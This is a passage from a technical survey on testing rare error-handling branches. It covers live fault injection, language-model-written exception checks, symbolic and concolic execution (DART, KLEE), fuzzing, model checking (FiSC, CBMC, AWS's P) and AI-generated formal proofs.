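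The rule-based faults seem more like defects in rare branches. A bug that stops a service from starting will make the first test fail, so it is unlikely to survive until release. But the models can produce faults that no rule covers. One such fault changed the code that handles a failed attachment, so that OpenStack reported a storage volume as attached when nothing could use it. Only the direct attempt to write to the volume and read it back revealed the problem. De Rosa and colleagues suggest using models to discover faults like this and then turning the useful ones into fixed rules, so that testers can reproduce them exactly.

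Neither method did much damage to Cinder, whose exception handling often kept the injected error from spreading. Depending on the method, between 47% and 75% of the faults injected into Cinder had no visible effect. Some of these faults may have been harmless or affected functions the workload did not use, so the figures do not measure how well Cinder's handlers work.

### Injecting failures into live systems

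Some companies inject failures into their live services because a laboratory lacks the real mix of traffic and equipment. Netflix popularized this practice, called chaos engineering, with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down servers in its live service. Deliberately switching Teams traffic at reduced capacity might have exposed Microsoft's defect before November 2026, at a time when engineers were watching.

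Injecting failures into a live system harms customers if a handler fails. Engineers can reduce the damage by limiting the injection to a small share of the traffic and stopping when error rates rise. But stopping the injection may not end the trouble, just as disabling the faulty code did not immediately end Google's outage. Live tests also cover far fewer failures than SQLite's loops, because nobody would try thousands of them on paying customers. Their oracles tend to be coarse, so they may detect a rise in error pages but miss a few lost records. Live injection is therefore a poor way to test handlers for the first time, though it is a sensible further check once they have passed tests elsewhere.

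### Error handling written by language models

Language models now write a large share of new code, including error-handling code. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can write the checks that start an exception path by detecting a problem and raising an exception. They removed these checks from 304 methods in 75 Java projects. They then gave a model each stripped method and the developers' exception tests, and asked it to add code that would pass the tests.

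Their system, EXCODER, also shows the model which variables and functions are available, how to construct the right exception, and which lines ran during each test. The table shows how often one attempt passed all the developers' tests of the method. The last column adds tests that two conventional tools generated from the original code, so it measures more closely whether the new code behaves like the original.

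| Model and method | Developers' tests | With generated tests added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, without EXCODER | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, with EXCODER | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, with EXCODER and up to four repairs | 96.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, without EXCODER | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, with EXCODER | 95.0% | 77.3% |

In the third row, the model received the error messages from its failed attempts and tried again. This added 10 percentage points on the developers' tests, which the model could see, but only about 3 when the generated tests counted too.

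Two programmers and an AI model, Claude Opus 5, then compared Qwen's code with the originals. EXCODER had produced code that passed the developers' tests for 263 methods. For 65 of these, or about 25%, the new code behaved differently from the original. In 41 of the 65, the new check let through some inputs that the original rejected. The share of wrong code was almost the same without EXCODER, so the extra information helped the model pass more tests but did not make code that passed more likely to be correct.

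In one example, a Tumblr video post can contain either embed code or a video file, but not both. The original method rejects a file unless the embed code is null. The model's version also accepts the file when the embed code is an empty string, so a program could create a post with both fields set. The developers' only test set the embed code to "something", and both versions reject the file in that case.

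Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Mini are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the pass rates probably understate what current models can do. A better model might guess the programmer's intention more often, but it could not learn from the test with "something" how to handle an empty string, because the test does not specify that. The study also covers only code that raises exceptions. Code that recovers from a failure, by restoring data or releasing memory, is harder to specify with a few examples.

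Models can also write the tests. Zhong and colleagues describe exLong, a 2025 system that generates tests for exceptional behaviour. Such tests can run handlers that people have neglected, but a model that derives its tests from existing code may treat a mistake in that code as intended behaviour. This is why DO-178C requires tests to come from requirements. If the same model writes both the check and its test, both may contain the same wrong assumption, and the test will pass.

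## How symbolic execution finds inputs that reach a rare branch

Fault injection reaches branches that run when an operation fails, but many rare branches depend on the program's input. Testing one of these requires an input that reaches it. Symbolic execution computes such an input by running the program on unknowns instead of concrete values, recording the conditions each branch places on them, and solving for values that meet those conditions.

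The following invented function handles status reports from a storage device. Code 70911 means that a disk has failed. Everything after the first line of the body is the error handler, which divides 1,000 blocks of data among the spare disks.

```c
int on_status(uint32_t code, uint8_t spares) {
  if (code != 70911) return 0;
  if (spares > 200) return -1;
  if (spares > 250) raise_alarm();
  return 1000 / spares;
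}
```

The code is a 32-bit number with about 4.3 billion possible values, so a uniformly random input reaches the handler with probability 2<sup>−32</sup>. At 1,000 tests a second, reaching it takes about 50 days on average. The handler also divides by zero when there are no spare disks. A random input triggers this fault with probability 2<sup>−40</sup>, so triggering it at the same rate takes about 35 years on average.

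Symbolic execution runs the function with the symbols *c* for the unknown code and *s* for the unknown number of spares. Both outcomes of the first `if` are possible, so execution splits into two copies. One copy adds the constraint *c* ≠ 70911 and returns. The other adds *c* = 70911 and enters the handler, where it splits again at later branches. The constraints added to a copy form its path condition. A constraint solver either finds values that satisfy the path condition or proves that none exist.

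| Where the path leads | Path condition | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | *c* ≠ 70911 | *c* = 0, *s* = 0 |
| Too many spares | *c* = 70911, *s* > 200 | *c* = 70911, *s* = 201 |
| Alarm | *c* = 70911, *s* ≤ 200, *s* > 250 | no such input exists |
| Division by zero | *c* = 70911, *s* ≤ 200, *s* = 0 | *c* = 70911, *s* = 0 |
| Normal division | *c* = 70911, *s* ≤ 200, *s* ≠ 0 | *c* = 70911, *s* = 1 |

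The solver gets 70911 directly from the constraint, so the handler is as easy to reach as any other branch. It also proves that no input can raise the alarm. A coverage report would list the alarm line as untested, but it would not show that no test can reach it.

The last two rows come from a branch that the programmer did not write. Symbolic execution tools treat a dangerous operation, such as a division or the use of a pointer, as a hidden branch between the safe case and the error. These branches can expose a missing check, which MC/DC cannot do. Given the Cloudflare fragment behind the outage of 5 December 2025 and an unknown `rule`, a symbolic execution tool for Lua should split on whether `rule.execute` exists and produce the combination that caused the crash.

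### Running a real input alongside the unknowns

Some code is too complicated for a solver. Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") reduces the problem by running the program on a real input and collecting the constraints along the way. Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), demonstrate it with a function much like this one:

```c
int h(int x, int y) {
  if (x != y)
    if (2 * x == x + 10) abort();
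  return 0;
}
```

DART starts with random values, which in one example are *x* = 269,167,349 and *y* = 889,801,541. The run passes the first check and fails the second, which gives the constraints *x* ≠ *y* and 2*x* ≠ *x* + 10. DART negates the last constraint and solves 2*x* = *x* + 10, keeping *x* ≠ *y*. The solution is *x* = 10, and a second run with that value and the old *y* reaches `abort()`. DART continues this way, each time reversing the latest branch that it has tried in only one direction.

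The real input helps with a check such as `x == hash(y)`, where `hash` scrambles its input too thoroughly for any solver to work backwards from the result. If a run with *y* = 42 shows that `hash(42)` is 567, the tool can keep *y* at 42 and set *x* to 567. Because it has considered only one value of *y*, it may miss a later branch that needs another.

DART records whether it has ever replaced an unknown with a real value in this way. If it has not and no untried branches remain, it reports that it has explored every feasible path. Otherwise it starts again from a new random input. DART found ways to crash 65% of about 600 functions in oSIP, a library for the protocol used in internet telephony.

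### KLEE and failing system calls

KLEE (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) instead splits the running program at each branch, as in the storage example, so it doesn't have to rerun the beginning of the program for every new path. When a path ends or reaches an error, KLEE solves the path condition and writes a test that engineers can run on the ordinary compiled program.

KLEE can also make system calls fail. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file or write to a disk. KLEE treats a failed call as another branch, and the user sets how many calls may fail on one path. KLEE can therefore find an input that makes the program write to the disk and simulate a full disk on the same path. SQLite's failure loops, by contrast, run on database operations its developers chose.

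The main experiment ran KLEE on the 89 programs in Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands such as `ls`, for about an hour each. KLEE's tests covered 84.5% of the programs' lines, compared with 67.7% for the test suite the developers had built up over 15 years. When KLEE did not simulate failing system calls, its coverage was 79.9%. Much of the gain from simulating these failures came from a few programs. Coverage of `pwd`, which prints the current directory, rose from 21.2% to 72.6%, while no other program gained more than 13.1 points.

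Random testing did much worse on a sample of 15 of these programs. Giving it 44% more tests raised average coverage by only 1%, because it kept revisiting the same easy paths.

KLEE found 56 serious bugs when run on more than 450 programs. Ten were in Coreutils, and three of those had been there since at least 1992. One of the ten was in `pr`, which prepares files for printing. The programmer had assumed that a remainder calculated from the column position would never be negative. Backspaces in a file could make the position negative, and the code then wrote past the end of a block of memory.

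The coverage figures somewhat overstate KLEE's advantage over the developers' tests, because those tests usually checked a program's output, while KLEE looked only for crashes and similar low-level errors. Cadar and colleagues partly made up for this by running two versions of the same command on the same unknown input and comparing their output. They found that one version of `comm`, which compares files, could treat two different files as identical.

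### What a completed path establishes

A completed path covers every input that satisfies its path condition, whereas an ordinary test checks only one input. The path in the last row of the storage table covers 200 values of *s*, so completing it shows that the division cannot fail for any number of spares from 1 to 200.

The same reasoning applies to any property that a programmer can write as an assertion, a check that stops the program if it is false. If the solver shows that the assertion cannot be false on a path, the property holds for every input that follows that path. Cadar and colleagues used this to compare two functions that calculate the remainder of *x* divided by *y*, one of which takes a shortcut when *y* is a power of two. Only two paths reached the assertion that the results were equal. KLEE proved the assertion on both paths, so the functions agree for every *x* and every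 nonzero *y*, about 18 billion billion pairs.

These proofs depend on KLEE and its solver working correctly, on the program behaving the same way each time, and on an accurate model of the operating system. They also apply only to paths that KLEE finished, and about 30% of the copies it had created were still running when the hour ran out. A handler may be safe on one path and faulty on another that runs the same lines, as in the FIFUZZ example.

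### Why the search rarely finishes

A program with *n* independent branches can have 2<sup>*n*</sup> paths, so 30 branches can produce more than a billion, a problem called path explosion. In KLEE's tests of Coreutils, the peak number of simultaneous copies of the program state averaged 51,385 per program. Tools choose which copies to run first, for example by favouring those close to untested code, but they may still run out of time before reaching a rare branch.

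Merging reduces the number of copies. After `if (a) x = 1; else x = 2;`, a tool can continue with a single copy in which *x* is "1 if *a* is true, otherwise 2". Thirty such branches need one copy instead of about a billion. However, merging makes the formula more complicated, and if later code depends on all those values, the solver may still have to work through many of the same combinations.

Godefroid's *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* proposes another remedy, which is to analyse functions separately and reuse the results. If a program calls two functions with 1,024 paths each, analysing them separately involves 2,048 paths, while analysing them together involves more than a million combinations. This reduction depends on summaries that accurately describe how each function affects its callers.

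A tool can also start inside the function that contains the rare branch and treat the function's arguments and stored data as unknown. This skips all the paths that lead to the function, but the tool can report errors in states that never occur. If every caller of `on_status` ensures at least one spare, the division by zero is a false alarm.

Such alarms are hard to judge. An engineer who read a warning that an object might be missing in Cloudflare's fragment could reasonably have dismissed it, since the object had always been there.

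Loops can produce a new path on every pass. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libtiff, a library that reads TIFF image files. Each file stores the number of entries in its directory as a 16-bit number, so a loop over the entries may run up to 65,535 times, and the tool has to account for the loop stopping after each pass. The usual remedy is to limit the number of passes. A 300-byte test file has room for only 23 entries, so 23 passes are enough for files of that size, but the search will then miss any fault that needs a longer file.

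A tool can avoid the limit by using a loop invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) explains that a suitable invariant lets the tool skip over the loop, but somebody has to find the invariant first.

Constraints can also be too hard to solve quickly, especially if they involve text, fractional numbers or unknowns multiplied together. Before Cadar and colleagues optimised KLEE, its solver took 92% of the running time. They divided constraints into unrelated groups and reused earlier answers, which cut the average time for the same work from 300 seconds to 20. When a constraint is still too hard, most tools, like DART, replace some of the unknowns with concrete values, so they are no longer guaranteed to cover every path.

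The tool may have no source code to analyse for libraries, databases and devices, so engineers write a simplified model of each one. KLEE's models of about 40 system calls took roughly 2,500 lines of code. The tool misses bugs in the code that handles a failure if the model leaves that failure out, and it reports false alarms if the model allows impossible results. *AutoStub* (2025) generates models automatically by evolving small programs that imitate a library function. The models were more than 90% accurate for 55% of the functions tested. That may be enough for finding test inputs, but a proof that relied on such a model could be wrong.

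### Fuzzers that aim at rare branches

Fuzzers avoid most of these problems because they run the program many times. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) has found many bugs in SQLite, but it mutates every part of the inputs it keeps, often destroying the part that made them useful. *FairFuzz* (Lemieux and Sen, 2017) changes AFL to protect that part.

FairFuzz counts how many inputs have reached each branch. It rounds the lowest count up to a power of two and treats every branch with no more hits than that as rare. If the rarest branch has had 17 hits, the cutoff is 32. FairFuzz then picks an input that reaches a rare branch and changes its bytes one at a time to find which ones the branch depends on. It leaves those bytes alone and mutates the others. On xmllint, a program that checks XML files, this raised the share of heavily mutated inputs that still reached the target branch from 6.6% to 31.8%.

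Lemieux and Sen ran FairFuzz and three versions of AFL on nine programs, with 20 runs of 24 hours each. FairFuzz often gained coverage faster, but by the end it had a clear lead on only two programs, and one of the AFL versions led on another. Part of xmllint's code chooses among 57 error messages. FairFuzz triggered 39 of them, ordinary AFL 33, and the other two AFL versions 22 each. FairFuzz missed one message that all three AFL versions triggered, the error for a name that is too long, probably because FairFuzz tends to produce short inputs.

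FairFuzz can aim only at a branch that some input has already reached, so it cannot aim at the storage handler. The check `code != 70911` compares all four bytes at once, so an input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as one with none. If the program compared the bytes one at a time, each correct byte would lead to a new branch. A fuzzer that kept the correct bytes would then need about 1,024 guesses (4 × 256) on average instead of 4.3 billion. xmllint compares keywords one byte at a time, which may explain why FairFuzz did so well on it.

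Hybrid tools use a solver for exact values and a fuzzer for everything else. Driller runs AFL until it stops making progress, then uses symbolic execution to get past the check blocking it. Lemieux and Sen point out that AFL may later mutate the value the solver found, so a hybrid could also benefit from FairFuzz's protection against such mutations. Symbolic execution still needs models of any libraries on the path.

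### Using language models to guide the search

Language models can help choose paths, solve constraints, simplify code and write models of libraries. The evidence that they help choose paths is weak so far. In *Agentic Concolic Execution* (2026), Luo, Zhao and colleagues let a model select which earlier input to explore next. In a preliminary test, the results did not differ significantly from those of conventional strategies, such as always continuing the newest path.

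*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested a related idea by telling models which path each test should follow. Among functions for which a model wrote working tests both with and without these hints, the hints raised coverage by 12.5 percentage points for the small model Gemma 3-12B but did not raise it for GPT-4.1. The models' main difficulty was writing tests that ran. Current models are much stronger than either and probably need such hints even less.

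Luo and colleagues built ConcoLLMic, a system that uses AI agents to describe and solve the constraints an input must meet. In one of their examples, a bug appears only if there are at most 20 numbers between two inputs that the computer can store exactly. A conventional tool follows the loop that counts these numbers and collects hundreds of constraints about individual steps. Developers had spent more than ten months on a special version of KLEE that could solve this kind of problem. In ConcoLLMic, one agent read the code and described the requirement in ordinary language. A second agent wrote a short Python program to find a solution, and chose 1.0 and 1.000002384185791.

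ConcoLLMic covered 115% to 233% more code than conventional symbolic execution tools and 81% more than AFL++, a successor to AFL. It also found 11 new bugs. According to its project page, ConcoLLMic ran for about 4 hours, compared with 48 for KLEE and AFL++, and cost about $0.21 per test case. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) instead gives numerical constraints to a solver and less mathematical ones to a language model.

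A language model's mistakes matter less in the inputs it proposes than in its claims that no input can reach a branch. ConcoLLMic runs each proposed input and checks whether it reaches the intended lines, so a wrong answer mostly wastes time. But running the program cannot confirm that a branch is unreachable. For the alarm in the storage example, a conventional solver provides a proof, whereas a language model alone provides only an unproven answer.

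Symbolon uses a language model to rewrite the program so that KLEE can handle it more easily. In the libtiff example, it limits the loop to 23 passes, replaces a calculated memory size with a constant and removes a line that prints a message. The rewritten program may behave differently, so Zhu and colleagues run the resulting tests on the original program to measure coverage. On 32 programs, Symbolon covered an average of 3.69 times as many lines as KLEE alone within the same 12 hours. Preparing a program took about 21 minutes and cost $11.58 on average.

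That average includes programs on which KLEE alone had barely worked. The gain was 22.75-fold on the Lua interpreter but only 33% on libtiff, in a separate one-hour run. Rewriting can also remove the branch that a tester needs. For instance, if the memory size is made constant, KLEE won't search for a file that would require an impossible amount of memory. A completed path in the rewritten program also doesn't prove anything about the original. Still, Zhu and colleagues used the method to improve the input descriptions for a Linux kernel fuzzer, which then found 21 previously unknown bugs.

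*Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) uses a language model to extract only the code that leads to a suspected flaw, with simple stand-ins for the rest. In *ATLANTIS* (2025), a language model writes a short Python stand-in for a library function, such as one that receives network data, and the system then repeats its comparison with real runs to check the stand-in.

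Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this approach, reported in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*. They used CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, on 11 web applications that depend on databases. An AI agent running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a model of each database and a contract for each of 5,406 functions, stating what the function should accept and return. CrossHair could run 4.5% of the functions without help, 29.5% after the application's framework had started, and 81% with the agent's models. It explored every path in only 3.6% of the functions.

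CrossHair reported a violation in 2,113 functions. A separate AI agent judged that 241 of these reports reflected real bugs, 1,281 were false alarms, and almost all the others came from limitations of the tool. Many of the false alarms involved data that the real database could never contain. After removing duplicates, Granberry and colleagues reproduced 221 bugs by running tests on the unmodified applications.

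The researchers also asked the same language model to just read the code and look for bugs. The full pipeline found 1,050 bugs, including 829 that the agent noticed while writing contracts, and cost at least $2,821. Direct reading found 1,824 bugs and cost about $1,637, including the tests to confirm them. One of the researchers examined 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them, and judged about 70% of each group to be real.

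On these figures, a team that could use only one method should have the model read the code. But CrossHair found 45 bugs that the model missed both when reading the code and when writing contracts. Almost all involved unusual inputs that looked harmless. In the chat program Zulip, for example, the interface accepted passwords of any length, but a library that measured password strength raised an exception above 100 characters, so the user received a server error.

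## Model checking and proof of error handlers

Symbolic execution follows a program's paths one by one and usually runs out of time before it has followed them all. Model checking explores the states a system can reach and tests a stated property in each. A state is a snapshot of everything that affects what the system can do next, such as the values in memory and the line each process has reached. A transition is a single step from one state to another.

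The invented function below is small enough to check by hand. Its lock keeps two processes from writing to the same file at once.

```c
int save_record(void) {
  take(lock);
  if (write_to_disk() != 0) return -1;
  release(lock);
  return 0;
}
```

A worker process calls this function again and again. If the write fails, the error handler, `return -1`, leaves the function without releasing the lock. A state consists of what the worker is doing and whether the lock is free, and the system can reach only four:

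| State | Worker | Lock | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waiting for the lock | free | 2 |
| 2 | writing | held | 1 if the write succeeds, 3 if it fails |
| 3 | in the error handler | held | 4 |
| 4 | waiting for the lock | held | none |

A safety property is a claim that something never happens, for example that the worker never waits for a lock it already holds. A liveness property is a claim that something eventually happens, for example that the lock always becomes free again after the worker takes it.

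The checker starts in state 1, follows every transition, and keeps a record of the states it has seen so that it explores each one only once. The safety property is false in state 4, so the checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there:

```
start              worker waiting      lock free
takes the lock     worker writing      lock held
write fails        worker in handler   lock held
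handler returns    worker waiting      lock held   (violation)
```

The liveness property also fails, because no transition leads out of state 4. A counterexample to a liveness property is a run in which the required event never occurs, so the run either reaches a dead end, as it does here, or loops forever.

If the programmer makes the handler release the lock, state 3 leads back to state 1, state 4 becomes unreachable, and the safety property holds. The liveness property also needs the assumption that every write eventually succeeds or fails, because the worker may stay in state 2 forever if the disk hangs.

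The table contains no probabilities, so the checker follows the transition to state 3 just as it follows the one back to state 1, even if only one write in a billion fails. It also continues after the handler returns. A fault-injection test that called the function once and confirmed that it returned −1 would cover the handler fully and still pass.

Model checking also covers rare combinations of conditions. A model of Cloudflare's firewall that represented rule actions and the kill switch would have included the case of an "execute" rule disabled by the kill switch, even though that combination had never occurred in production before December 2025.

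The drawback is how quickly the number of states grows. Twenty of these workers, each with its own lock, together have 4<sup>20</sup> reachable states, or about 1.1 trillion. This growth is called state explosion, and no form of model checking avoids it entirely.

### Running a file system inside a checker

One approach is to check the real program as it runs. Yang, Twohey and colleagues (2004), in *Using Model Checking to Find Serious File System Errors*, ran the whole Linux kernel inside a model checker called FiSC to test three widely used file systems: ext3, JFS and ReiserFS. A file system has to recover from a crash that could happen at any moment, but each test that crashed and restarted a real machine took a minute or more.

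FiSC starts with an empty disk. It restores a saved state, applies one operation, such as creating or renaming a file, checks the result, and saves the new state if it differs from those already seen. It also simulates crashes in which only some of the pending writes have reached the disk, then runs the file system's repair program and compares the outcome with the data that should have survived. It also crashes the repair program partway through and runs it again.

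To reach rare branches, the researchers replaced some of the kernel's decisions with a call to `choose(n)`, which makes FiSC explore all *n* outcomes. For example, ext3 writes its journal to disk after a set time. Replacing the clock check with `choose(2)` makes FiSC explore both writing and waiting in every state that reaches that point. FiSC also makes memory requests fail one at a time, much as SQLite's failure loops do, but starting from many saved states.

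FiSC found 32 serious bugs, ten of which could permanently destroy data that was supposed to be safe. A file system records changes in a journal so that it can repeat them after a crash, and it must keep the journal until those changes are on the disk. All three file systems had a similar bug in which the recovery code could clear the journal too early, so a second crash at that moment would lose both the changes and the record of them. In ext3's repair program, any test of recovery would have run the line that should have forced the changes onto the disk, but that line did nothing. The developers had mistakenly defined the command as empty when they moved the code out of the kernel.

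Two other bugs were in ext2, an older file system that shares some of the kernel's code. Its search routine returned the same result when it found nothing as when it ran out of memory, so a user could delete a directory full of files without permission when memory was short.

Counterexamples also helped to test the patches. After JFS's developers fixed two crashes that followed failed memory requests, FiSC replayed the original traces and confirmed that those crashes no longer occurred, but a full check found a new crash within seconds. The second patch fixed that crash but introduced a fault that could make the repair program delete an entire directory.

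FiSC never finished exploring any of the file systems. It ran out of memory after 10,800 states of ext3 and 630 of ReiserFS, even though the researchers used tiny disks and no more than 15 files and directories. It also ran only one process at a time, so it could not find bugs that occur only when two operations overlap. Yang and colleagues describe their work as far from verification.

### Checking source code up to a bound

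Another approach is to encode the source code and a possible violation of a property in a single logical formula. CBMC, the tool described in *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023), does this after copying the body of each loop a fixed number of times, called the bound. The formula covers all paths up to the bound, whereas symbolic execution solves a separate formula for each path. A solution to CBMC's formula is a counterexample, and if there is none, no run within the bound can violate the property.

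In one example, CBMC checks a function that returns the absolute value of a signed 32-bit integer. The function fails for only one of about 4.3 billion inputs, −2,147,483,648, because its absolute value is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. The solver took about 4 milliseconds to find this input. Without the overflow check enabled, however, CBMC reported "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" because it had no property to check.

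A loop bound that is too low can also make CBMC miss a fault. Kroening and colleagues give an example of a loop that sometimes takes a lock, releases the lock if a counter is not zero, and then always reduces the counter by one. On a pass that does not take the lock, the counter wraps around from zero to a very large number, so on the next pass the program releases a lock it never took. CBMC misses this bug with a bound of one pass and finds it with a bound of two.

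CBMC can add an unwinding assertion, which checks that a loop always ends within the chosen bound. If the assertion holds, the analysis has covered every possible execution of the loop. For a binary search of a 16-element array, a bound of six is enough, so CBMC can prove that the search never reads outside the array. If a loop can run forever, the assertion fails at every bound.

One alternative is *k*-induction, which *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants* (2015) automates for C programs. The tool first checks that the property holds for the first *k* steps. It then checks that whenever the property holds for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next step. If both checks succeed, the property holds however long the program runs. If not, the tool tries a larger *k*, up to a limit.

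In *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (2020), Chong, Cook and colleagues describe how they used CBMC with unwinding assertions on a basic C library at Amazon Web Services. One engineer and two interns checked 171 functions in 24 weeks, mainly for memory errors. They found 83 issues, and developers accepted a fix for every one. Fifty-seven were uses of null pointers, which a program often gets when a memory request fails. Only two of the 83 issues were high severity, and 50 were low severity.

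For each function, the team wrote a short program called a harness, which looks like a unit test but leaves the inputs unknown. The harness also contains assumptions about those inputs, which can exclude the failure that matters. In one published harness, the memory allocation for an argument may fail, but a later line assumes that it succeeded, because the function relies on its callers to check for failure. The proof is valid for that function, but someone still has to verify the callers.

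AWS therefore writes these assumptions into the library as assertions, which run in every ordinary test. Some of these assertions exposed inconsistent tests in another AWS library. Model checking has since become routine for some of the company's programmers. Tuttle's *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* reports that more than 20 developers in three teams have written over 800 memory-safety proofs, and that their systems check as many as 6,000 proofs a day.

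In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured how many faults such proofs find. They put 89 known memory faults back into four operating systems for small devices. Other members of the team, who knew which functions were faulty but not what the faults were, wrote 73 proofs for CBMC. These found 66 of the faults, or 74%, and eight more after the researchers increased a bound or included more code. Ten went undetected because CBMC ran out of memory. The proofs also exposed 19 new faults. The 21 proofs that the researchers timed took an average of 87 minutes each to write.

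The proof writers increased each loop's bound only until the analysis covered every reachable line. As a result, the proofs missed several faults in code that copied text into a fixed-size buffer, because a few iterations were enough to cover the copying line but not to overflow the buffer.

Coverage was still useful for finding bad proofs. FreeRTOS's engineers had written their own proof for a function that processes network packets. It mistakenly fixed the packet's length at an invalid value, so the analysis reached only 10.76% of the code. A coverage report would have shown the problem. In *Verifying Verified Code?*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) checked the AWS library again with two different tools, SeaHorn and KLEE, and argue for comparing specifications across several techniques as another safeguard.

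### Checking a design before writing the code

A design has far fewer states than the program that implements it, because engineers can describe the messages that servers exchange and leave out details such as memory management. A single transition, "this server crashes", then applies in every state, including during recovery from an earlier crash.

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that engineers at AWS have used model checking on difficult designs since 2011. They began with TLA+, a language close to ordinary mathematics. Many programmers found it hard to learn, and AWS later adopted P, in which a design is a set of state machines that send each other messages.

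In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe how the company used P on its storage service, S3. For years, S3 could briefly return an old version of an object after a customer had replaced it. Ending this behaviour required changes to several parts of the system that tracks stored objects. The team modelled the new design in P and removed several errors early in development. On the Aurora database, modelling in P and TLA+ helped engineers reduce the network round trips needed to commit a change from two to one and a half without losing any safety property.

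Code that implements a correct design can still be faulty. Yuan and colleagues found many catastrophic failures caused by empty or unfinished handlers, a kind of mistake that a design model would not contain. To reduce this gap between design and code, AWS uses PObserve, which compares a running system's logs with the behaviour its P model allows. PObserve checks only behaviour that has occurred, so a handler that has not run since the last change remains unchecked.

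The model may also leave out the cause of a failure. Brooker and Desai give the example of metastable failures, in which a brief overload makes clients retry their requests, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the original cause is gone. Google's Service Control had a similar problem in June 2025, when its restarting copies overloaded a database. A model without timing or load cannot represent such failures. Even a model that includes them needs a suitable property to check, and Brooker and Desai write that this behaviour does not fit neatly into the categories of safety and liveness. AWS increasingly studies it with simulations.

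### Tracing lost error codes

Even a correct error handler is useless if the failure is never reported to it. In the Linux kernel, a function that fails usually returns an error code, which each caller should either handle or pass on. In *EIO* (2008), Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to find callers that did neither. Their tool traces 34 common error codes from the functions that produce them to their callers, and reports any caller that discards a code. The tool, which does not explore the kernel's states, analysed all of Linux's file systems in 47 seconds.

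Of 9,022 calls that could return one of these codes, 1,153, or about 13%, ignored the result. This count excludes 39 false alarms, mostly places where the caller detected the failure in another way. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting an error as handled if the program merely checked for it.

In HFS, an older Apple file system, the function `find_init` requests memory and returns an error code if it gets none. Eleven of its 14 callers ignored the error code, and at least one went on to use the memory it had not been given, which could crash the system or corrupt data.

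File systems ignored 19.6% of the error codes from writing operations but only 4.3% of those from reading. The ignored read errors all came from prefetching data, where a failure does little harm because the program can read the data again later. An ignored write error can mean that the user's data are gone. When Gunawi and colleagues injected write failures during journal recovery, the kernel discarded the error and continued without reporting the failed recovery to the file system.

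About three-quarters of the ignored codes came from functions whose callers ignored the result more often than not, so carelessness does not explain most of these cases. Gunawi and colleagues suspect that programmers dropped the error because the file system had no way to recover from it. In those cases, adding a check would accomplish little until somebody decided what the program should do next. *Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues, 2009) later extended the analysis to error codes that a program saves and then overwrites before checking them.

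### Generating tests from false claims

A counterexample can also serve as a test. To get a test for a rare branch, an engineer gives the checker the claim that the branch never runs. If the claim is false, the checker returns a trace that reaches the branch, and the inputs and events in that trace are the test. In the lock example, the checker answers the claim "the handler never runs" with a trace in which the worker takes the lock and the write fails. If the checker proves the claim after a complete search, no test can reach the branch.

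The same method works for MC/DC. The engineer, or more often the tool, adds an assertion that no run lets a particular condition decide the outcome, and the checker searches for a run that violates it. Kroening and colleagues used CBMC this way on the climb control code in a drone's autopilot. CBMC produced five tests that together achieve nearly full MC/DC. Two of them pass through the control loop six times, probably because one branch runs only after the errors from earlier passes add up to more than a limit.

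Such a test still needs an oracle, and Gay, Staats and colleagues found that tests generated this way can do worse than random ones.

### What DO-333 lets proof replace

RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, in 2011. It allows developers of airborne software to use model checking, theorem proving and abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation is a kind of static analysis that computes a superset of the program's possible behaviors. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. CBMC would not meet this requirement if it were run with too small a bound and no unwinding assertion. Developers must also justify every assumption in the analysis.

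A proof can replace many reviews of requirements and designs, and many of the tests that check code against its low-level requirements. If developers prove a property of the source code, they also have to show that it still holds in the compiled program.

Structural coverage measures tests, so it does not apply to a proof. For the parts of the software that proof covers, DO-333 replaces it with four demonstrations:

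- The proofs cover each requirement completely.
- The requirements are complete, so they specify an output for every input condition.
- The code has no unintended dependencies between its inputs and outputs.
- The code contains nothing dead or deactivated that developers have not accounted for.

The demand for complete requirements matters most for error handlers, because somebody must then specify what happens after a failed write or a missing sensor reading. MC/DC requires this only indirectly, when a coverage gap leads an engineer back to the requirements.

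Developers must still test formally verified software on the type of computer it will run on, because the proof relies on a model of the processor, its devices and their timing. If a sensor fails in a way that the model does not include, the proof does not cover the handler's response.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the main obstacle to proving software correct was the labour of writing proofs. The model checker CBMC needs little guidance but mostly checks simple properties such as memory safety. Proving that a program does what its users want usually takes many intermediate steps, which specialists wrote by hand. AI systems now write many of these steps, and a separate program checks them. If that checker is sound, it will not accept a wrong step.

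Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and its proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in many of the steps, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. In Dafny, the success rate for verification alone had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

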